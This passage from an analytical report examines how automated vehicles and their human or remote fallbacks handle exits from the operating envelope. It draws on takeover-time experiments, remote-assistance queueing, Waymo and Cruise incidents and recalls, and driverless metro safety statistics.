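In queueing theory, this is a finite-source queue, because the requests come from a fixed number of cars and a car that is already waiting makes no new ones. Call centres usually plan staffing with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many people are on hold. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes using this formula for remote operators. At six requests an hour from each of the 2,500 cars, 15,000 requests would arrive each hour, and the formula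 would have no stable answer because the queue would grow forever. The finite-source queue stops growing only because most of the fleet is already stopped and waiting.

The example doesn't account for waiting cars that might solve the problem themselves, which would shorten the queue, or for those that would block the cars behind them and cause more requests. If each request took two minutes instead of one, the limit would fall from 1.7 requests an hour to about 0.9.

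Remote driving needs more staff because the operator stays with the vehicle. In one scenario in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), three operators for every ten trucks were busy 72% of the time, but the trucks were in use only 14% of the time. When operators are busy this much, it may be a sign that vehicles are waiting.

The calculation also assumes that cars run into trouble independently. A power cut like the one in San Francisco in 2025 affects many of them in the same minute. If all 2,500 requested help together, 70 assistants would need about 36 minutes to answer each car once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups, using 2018 data from the robotaxi company Cruise. It still finds a large potential saving over having one person per car, but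 a company has to decide how large a group to staff for. More assistants would not create more places to stop. Kröger and Brettin, who studied only private cars, note that a shoulder with room for one stranded vehicle may not have room for a fleet.

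## Evidence on people asked to take over

The risk of a handover depends on how likely the person is to take over in time and how well they drive afterwards. Researchers have studied both since about 2000, mostly by giving volunteers in a driving simulator something else to do and then sounding an alarm.

### What the experiments measure

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look up, work out what is happening, choose a response, reach the controls and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes four points at which researchers stop timing the response: when the driver's gaze moves, when their eyes reach the road, when their hands touch the wheel, and when they brake or steer. The last is usually called the takeover time. Some experiments also measure how well the driver then controls the car, including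 how hard they brake, whether they check the mirrors and how steadily they hold the lane.

The time people take to put their hands on the wheel is the least informative measure for safety. They can grab the wheel before they understand anything about the road, so a system that treats a touch on the wheel as a successful handover may give control to someone who doesn't yet know why the alarm sounded.

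Takeover time is a better measure, but it has a similar weakness, because a driver who brakes hard for no good reason scores as a fast responder. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake, which the usual measure counts as taking over, but could do nothing further to prevent a collision.

### Five seconds or seven

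In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. They put 32 BMW employees in a simulator at 120 km/h and told them the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. While each driver was doing a visually demanding task on a screen, the car in front swerved away to reveal a crash in the lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, 5 or 7 seconds before the driver's car would hit it. The next lane was empty, so the driver could brake or steer around the crash.

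A second group drove the same road manually, with no alarm. The researchers analysed data from 28 drivers in the automated group and 13 in the manual group. They counted an action as deliberate only if the driver turned the wheel at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal at least 10% of the way.

| Average | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
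| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given less warning reacted sooner, but their reactions were generally worse. Three drivers in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some might have hit a car in their blind spot if there had been one.

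The drivers with 7 seconds spent more than half of the extra time before they acted, which left them less than one additional second for the manoeuvre. They still braked or swerved about three times as hard as the manual drivers, so 7 seconds was too little for distracted drivers to do as well as people who had been driving all along. The experiment doesn't show how much warning is enough, because the difference in peak acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant.

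### Forty seconds to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after the driver takes back control. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds or more.

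For about the first 10 seconds after taking over, drivers made few steering corrections, which the researchers interpret as a delay before the drivers had really resumed control. A burst of corrections followed, and steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Most drivers could probably manage a straight, quiet road during that time, but a driver who has to avoid something in the first 10 seconds must do so when their control is weakest.

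Drivers steered better when the automation switched off on a schedule than when it switched off because they had looked away. In the second case, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers do better when they expect the change, but noted that switching off at regular intervals isn't a practical way to keep them attentive. Few exits from the operating envelope are scheduled, and a system that switches off because the driver is inattentive hands over control at a bad time.

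According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, two research groups found it almost impossible for drivers to regain stable control in some situations, and recommended that the car then stop by itself without issuing a takeover request.

### The average and the slow tail

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the slowest average, the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, and drivers took nearly 20 seconds because they had no reason to hurry.

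Where a study compared two conditions directly, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the average.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no other task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

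The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

The figure of 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, and many of the drivers measured took longer. It also measures only when they acted, not whether the action was safe. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) nevertheless cites it as what is "generally considered the minimum time" a driver needs to regain control safely. Two of the researchers behind the figure, Martens and Zhang (2020), pointed out in a presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual times could have been much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Designers who want to prevent collisions therefore need to know about the slowest drivers.

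Adding a fixed safety margin to the average takeover time doesn't solve the problem either, because the spread around the average tends to rise with it. Across the studies, the correlation between the two was 0.82. In conditions that slow the average driver most, such as holding a tablet, the slowest drivers also fall further behind the average.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) examined non-emergency transitions, such as leaving a motorway. Twenty-six people in a simulator either watched the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to drive. Readers were slower to take over, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

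Some of the slow drivers could probably have responded faster but had no reason to. But the requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so drivers would have been expecting the next one. Stanton advised designers to allow for the full range of times rather than the mean or median. Eriksson added that a short warning in a routine handover, such as 7 seconds, could itself make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

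### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 12 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways and 26 who drove a simulator and were given similar prompts.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
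| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The road drivers were faster, possibly for reasons other than danger. They had taken extra driver training, a safety driver sat beside them, and they could switch off the automation with the brake or steering wheel, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. Times in the two settings followed similar patterns, and the researchers concluded that simulators are good for comparing conditions. On this evidence, a simulator can show that a tablet slows people down, but not how many seconds a real driver will need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, also reports that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

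More seriously, simulators can't reproduce months of uneventful use. Gold and colleagues' drivers had practised responding to the alarm, and it sounded about 14 minutes into the automated test drive. Someone who owns a Level 3 car might go for weeks without a request and then get one when drowsy. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the duration of automated driving because many papers did not report them. Volunteers also know that someone is watching them and that a crash won't injure them.

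Recordings from ordinary driving avoid some of these problems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without any request. The researchers reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off.

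Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The danger therefore usually kept increasing briefly after the person took control.

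This doesn't mean that they drove badly. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. It keeps falling until the driver brakes at more than 3.3 m/s² relative to the car in front (10² ÷ 30), and brakes take a moment to build up force. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five. Counting a fallback as complete when the driver touches the brake would leave out this period.

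Each recording begins with a system switching off, so the recordings would not include a driver who should have intervened but never did. Many come from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these volunteers may be more interested in automation than most people.

The car can also leave the driver almost no time to take over. In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane. That is less than the shortest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis.

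### Why watching is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

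People monitor badly because monitoring is dull. Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war vigilance research, which had found that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. People take over badly because skills fade without practice, and because an operator who hasn't been controlling the process doesn't have a current picture of it. Plant operators, she noted, sometimes arrived well before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver who has been watching a film has only a few seconds to do the same.

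Bainbridge's main irony is that better automation makes this problem worse. An operator whose system fails once a year, rather than every day, has had almost no practice at taking over, and the one failure is likely to be unusual. Training can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, examines two aviation accidents in which trained pilots failed to recover after the automation handed over control, and attributes this partly to poor feedback from the aircraft. It also cites an experiment in which drivers who could see how reliable the automation was responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner on average. Better displays may therefore reduce the problem, although most drivers will never get training comparable to a pilot's.

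Train drivers at GoA2 mostly watch while the system drives. They look out for people on the line, whom ATP can't detect, so a lapse in attention removes the only protection against hitting someone. Bainbridge's explanation fits Brandenburger's early finding that these drivers were more fatigued than remote staff whom the automation called when needed.

A remote fallback user who has other work between requests avoids some of the boredom, but when a request arrives they first have to work out which vehicle sent it and where that vehicle is. Any connection delay adds to their response time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the picture from a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 4 metres out of date, and the command to brake then has to travel back. Someone already helping another car may not be available. Takeover times for people sitting in the car therefore probably underestimate how long a remote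 user needs.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she was looking at her phone for much of the trip.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. An alert at first detection would have given the operator slightly more time than the shorter warning in Gold and colleagues' experiment.

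The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

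The crash is closer to a test of Bainbridge's argument than of Level 3, because the operator had to supervise continuously, whereas a Level 3 user may look away. Uber's safety case depended on her staying alert through hours of driving in which she rarely had to do anything, and the company had no dependable way of noticing when her attention lapsed.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Honda put the first approved Level 3 feature on the market. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons equipped with a traffic-jam system in Japan, and it stopped making the Legend soon afterwards. Mercedes-Benz started selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for use on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. It also offered a version in Nevada and California. BMW followed in 2024 with a 60 km/h system for the 7 Series in Germany. Mercedes-Benz reportedly left Drive Pilot out of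 its revised S-Class in early 2026.

These cars provide limited evidence about human takeover, because their makers reduced how much depended on it. At 60 km/h, a car often has room to wait for the driver to respond and still stop, and Drive Pilot brakes to a halt if the driver doesn't respond. A good safety record could mean that drivers respond reliably, or that the car rarely needs them to. Sales figures don't show which explanation is right either, since buyers may reject a feature because it is expensive or works only in traffic jams.

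### How much warning would be enough

Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Ten seconds is also the limit for the first system approved in Britain, according to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*. That would have been enough time for most drivers in most experiments to act, but not for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, nor for Merat and colleagues' drivers to regain steady control.

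The experiments are also too small to show that any warning time is dependable. If all 28 drivers in an experiment take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 drivers in a row to take over in time under the same conditions. The whole meta-analysis had 4,556 participants, spread over hundreds of conditions.

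A longer warning would give more of the slow drivers time to take over, but it wouldn't help a driver who has fainted, and the car can give one only if it detects the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a 40-second warning requires the car to identify the end of its operating envelope more than 1.4 km ahead. A map makes this possible at the end of a motorway, where a driver who is awake has ample time to take over and the car can slow down if the driver doesn't respond. Debris behind a truck may come into view only a few seconds away. Drivers aren't a dependable fallback for hazards like this, so the car has to be able to stop or avoid the debris without them.

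## The record of driverless cars outside their envelope

Robotaxis have no driver who could take over, so when one leaves its operating envelope, its safety depends on the five conditions for a safe halt: the car notices that it has left the envelope, it stops in a suitable place, it is protected there, it is recovered quickly, and few other cars need help at the same time. Most of these conditions have failed in publicly known cases.

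Most of the known incidents involve Waymo, partly because it runs the largest American fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts that fleet at 4,488 cars. Waymo has also had to describe many of the incidents in recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive, and rarely brings them back to a workshop.

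| Waymo recall | Vehicles | Events behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car in a flood | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy to follow |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents | No freeway driving; final remedy to follow |
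| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software, installed by 6 November |

### School buses and floods

In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its stop signals showing must stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began slowing or stopping for buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had yielded to a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off.

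The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. It then applied a rule about not blocking buses when it should have kept to the rule about waiting for them.

Waymo had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025, but regulators doubt that it was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 of the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying in a filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November. The total is hidden, so the number of later incidents is unknown. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. The National Transportation Safety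 Board (NTSB) is investigating one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

The counts from Austin differ too. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations connected with this software behaviour. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation, there had been at least two dozen violations in the city, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At least four of those came after the software update.

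The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that none of the events involved a collision. It was confident that its cars do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. Waymo may well be right, but we can't compare the violations by all of Austin's drivers with the two dozen by a small fleet without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

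On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and, instead of stopping, went ahead at reduced speed. But Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that it entered the water at roughly 40 mph, the speed limit.

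Waymo responded by narrowing the cars' operating envelope, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Whoever decides which roads are at risk each day then takes over much of the car's job of recognizing the hazard. The restrictions did not work everywhere. In May, videos showed two Waymos stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company then paused service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee.

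According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. The recall came after one of them drove into an active emergency.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into work zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working.

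In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo doesn't specify whether the software in the Bay Area entries missed the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or did both. A car that doesn't recognise a work zone needs better perception, while one that recognises it but enters to avoid something else needs different priorities. The remedy addressed both problems, made the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

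A passenger noticed at once when one of these cars left its operating envelope. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May when it drove into a work zone and sped up, although he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. According to Rivers, its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The company says that none caused a collision or an injury. These figures can't show whether the June software helped, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it. Waymo had also expanded its freeway rides to Miami in May and Austin in September.

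The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The agency told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May entries. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted by Kelety. Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume the service and would keep testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. It was still providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for closed lanes.

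The traffic break on Interstate 280 was harder for software than a row of cones. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and no sign tells drivers to stay behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because it seemed the obvious thing to do. On Interstate 280, the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan expects such a car would probably avoid hitting anything, but he worries about the crew further along, who may be working on a road they believe is empty.

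He argues that driving is a social activity and that robotaxis will have to learn its unwritten parts one incident at a time. The recall for intersections with manual traffic control supports his argument. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would have remembered that the officer was still there. On 6 November, the day of the traffic break, Waymo finished updating its cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

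In most of these recalls, the car detected the bus, the water or the officer but then did the wrong thing. The earlier formula for expected harm uses a single probability, *n*, for noticing an exit. It would be more accurate to split *n* into the probability that the car detects the relevant object and the probability that it then concludes it must stop. If each is 0.95, the car gets both right only about 90% of the time, and better sensors can improve only the first probability.

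### When the person gets it wrong

Waymo calls its remote assistants "fleet response" agents. In a case described in NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), one of these agents made the outcome worse.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

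The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The prompt's wording may be a weakness because it asks two things at once. An agent who could see a bus but no lights would answer "No", and so would one who couldn't tell that it was a bus. The car also acted on the answer even though it had already stopped for the bus, which may be another weakness. A more cautious design would keep the car waiting after a single "No" and require a second check before it passed anything that looked like a school bus. This would cause some delay at ordinary buses and parked vans.

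This case is hard to reconcile with Koopman's view that remote assistance has no safety-critical role. The car was safe while it waited, and it started moving on the assistant's advice. According to School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use these operators.

Having a person monitor the car doesn't always prevent crashes either. Federal investigators are examining 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from Avride, a company that supplies robotaxis to Uber. According to the Dallas Observer, a human was monitoring the automation at the moment of impact in all 16. Videos showed cars moving into occupied lanes, failing to slow for the car ahead and hitting stationary objects. Most of these seem to be driving errors in ordinary conditions, so they may be weak evidence about what happens when a car leaves its envelope. But they are consistent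 with experimental evidence that people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works.

Passengers have no duty to act, but some can ask for a stop. Waymo has a Pull Over command in its app and on the car's screen, Tesla's Cybercab has a similar command and a stop button, and a Zoox vehicle has a button that calls the company's support staff. These controls might have helped someone in Slade's position, who realised something was wrong before the car detected it. However, Waymo's command makes the car look for a safe place to stop, and a car that hasn't recognised a work zone may stop somewhere unsafe.

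At other times the job falls to someone with more urgent work, such as the police officer who had to get a Waymo out of an ambulance's way during the Austin shooting. California's new rules for emergency calls are meant to shorten such conversations.

### Harm from the stop itself

In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, collided with a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her as it pulled over. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to the Cyprus Mail.

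Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because driving the few metres to the kerb usually carries little risk. After a collision, however, somebody may be lying beside or underneath the car. The harm of driving to a better place (*M* in the earlier comparison of options) could then be far greater than the harm of waiting in the lane for several minutes.

A Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 did these things in a safer order. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit the child, who fell and then walked to the kerb. The car came to rest in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child had minor injuries. This case was easier than Cruise's because the child had got up and moved away, but it also shows that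 a remote assistant can find out where everyone is before the car moves again.

Braking can injure people even when the car hits nothing. Engadget relays a TechCrunch report, based on workplace-safety data, that Waymo's and Zoox's cars caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also told TechCrunch that the driving software sometimes shut down and the car stopped abruptly. Such injuries are one drawback of a sensitive detector. The data probably miss some of them, because employers have to report only certain injuries.

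### Many cars at once

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused what Waymo called "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, waiting for responses. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

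The figure of 7,000 counts only successful crossings, not how many cars got stuck or for how long. As a rough check on staffing, if all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, the 70 or so assistants whom Waymo had on duty two months later could have handled them in 100 minutes. Since the cars requested help only occasionally, the requests must have arrived in a short burst, taken much longer than a minute each, or reached a smaller team. In the queue model, any of these would leave cars stopped, waiting for an answer.

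Waymo said that it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It was also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". Fewer questions will shorten the queue but also remove a human check, so the change is an improvement only if the car is usually right in the cases where it now asks. The school bus case in Austin shows that the human check can also be wrong, so the change may be reasonable, but Waymo would need to compare how often the cars and the human checkers err.

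Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman asked how the cars would cope with an earthquake. Both think companies should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This seems right, because the more cars a company has, the further it will fall behind in a citywide event if it has staffed for an average day.

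In Wuhan in 2026, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget. In San Francisco the cars still worked, and an assistant who answered could send one on its way, so more remote assistants would have shortened the delays. They might have done little in Wuhan. When the fault is in a system that all the cars share, advice may be useless, and the company may have to repair the system or send people out to move each car.

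### What the crash rates can settle

The best evidence in the companies' favour is that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found roughly 65% fewer crashes in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo claims a larger reduction in serious crashes. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the figure as thirteenfold over 170 million miles, or about 92%, and more recent versions of the claim put it at 94% or 95%. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found the company's crash rate per million miles falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road.

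These results are for Waymo and don't necessarily apply to other robotaxis. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers while the company was introducing them in Austin.

Even for Waymo, a low overall crash rate is compatible with poor handling of unusual events, because such events make up so little of the driving. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in all conditions and a robotaxi has 0.35, which is 65% fewer. Now suppose that the robotaxi spends 0.1% of its miles outside its envelope and crashes there ten times as often as a human would. Its overall rate becomes

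0.999 × 0.35 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.36,

which is still 64% fewer crashes than human drivers have. A difference of one percentage point would disappear in the uncertainty of any real study.

The overall crash rate still limits how badly the car can be performing outside its envelope. If it crashed a hundred times as often as a human there, the overall reduction in crashes would fall to about 55%, and researchers would be more likely to notice. Waymo can therefore fairly reply that unusual events, at their present frequency, have not cancelled out its advantage. The invented example also assumes that people drive equally well in all conditions, but they too crash more in floods and work zones.

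But most of the incidents in this record were not crashes, so they don't raise the crash rate. Examples include passing a school bus without hitting a child, blocking an ambulance, and driving through a work zone while the crew is elsewhere. The 11 closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no injuries, but 11 is too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the chance of an injury in each could still be as high as about 24%, by the same 95% standard that applied to the takeover experiments.

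Crash rates also depend on where a company lets its cars drive. Waymo has now withdrawn from freeways and from roads likely to flood. Part of any change in its crash rate next year will come from the different mix of roads, whether or not the cars have become better at recognising cones or water.

### What goes uncounted

NHTSA's first investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses began with a news report. The opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no reports from the manufacturer and one media account, of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. In its later recall filing, Waymo dated the first known event to the same day and said its own monitoring had identified it. A company can therefore know about a dangerous manoeuvre that regulators learn about from the media.

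The number of incidents the public hears about depends heavily on who is recording. The bus on East Oltorf Street had several external cameras, including some on its stop arms to catch drivers who don't stop. A district without such cameras would have documented far fewer violations by the same cars. Austin publishes an online dashboard of robotaxi incidents, which listed 31 for 2026 by mid-May. Dallas has nothing similar for its residents, so the dashboard is not evidence that Austin has the bigger problem.

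Official statements can also omit many incidents. The DMV cited two recent incidents when it announced the freeway ban, while Waymo's recall documents listed 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October. An exit from the envelope may never become public unless the car hits something, a passenger films it or a regulator asks about it.

Under-reporting affects human drivers as well. Few people film an ordinary motorist who squeezes past a traffic break, and many minor crashes never reach the police. A robotaxi records its surroundings, and its company can look up what happened. Some of the apparent gap between robotaxis and people at cones and school buses may come from this difference in recording and reporting.

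Researchers would need to know both how many unusual events the cars met and how many went wrong to judge how well the cars handle them. Companies tend to publish only one of these numbers. Waymo gave the number of successful crossings during the power cut, but not the number of stalled cars. For school buses, it gave 12 citations over about seven weeks and, separately, "thousands" of encounters a week. If that means 2,000 a week, there was roughly one citation for every 1,200 encounters. The true rate of illegal passes was probably higher, since Waymo's first known illegal pass did not lead to a citation.

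## The record of driverless railways in degraded operation

A metro train that stops between stations has advantages that a stopped robotaxi lacks. The signalling holds other trains back, and control room staff can see that the train has stopped and have a plan for reaching it. But some of the worst accidents on automated railways happened when the signalling failed to detect a stopped train, or when staff took manual control.

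### Too few accidents to compare

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line at GoA4, up from 13 in 2000. According to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), these lines totalled 2,279 km, which was 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than in 2020. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km for the same year, from a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger. The two counts may use different definitions of a metro. Six driverless lines have since opened in Riyadh, totalling 176 km according to Gulf News' *List*.

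UITP's survey has no accident figures, and nobody seems to publish a worldwide accident rate for unattended lines. We could learn little from even a complete count, because serious metro collisions are so rare. Suppose metros with drivers, which make up 89% of total metro length, had eight serious collisions in some period. If driverless lines were as safe and equally busy, we would expect them to have about one. There would be about a 37% chance that they had none, so a record without collisions would be weak evidence that they were safer.

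The comparison would also be unfair. Driverless lines are mostly newer, and many have platform doors, which keep people off the track whether or not the train has a driver. And if staff are driving a GoA4 train by hand when it crashes, people compiling accident statistics might disagree about whether to count the accident against automation.

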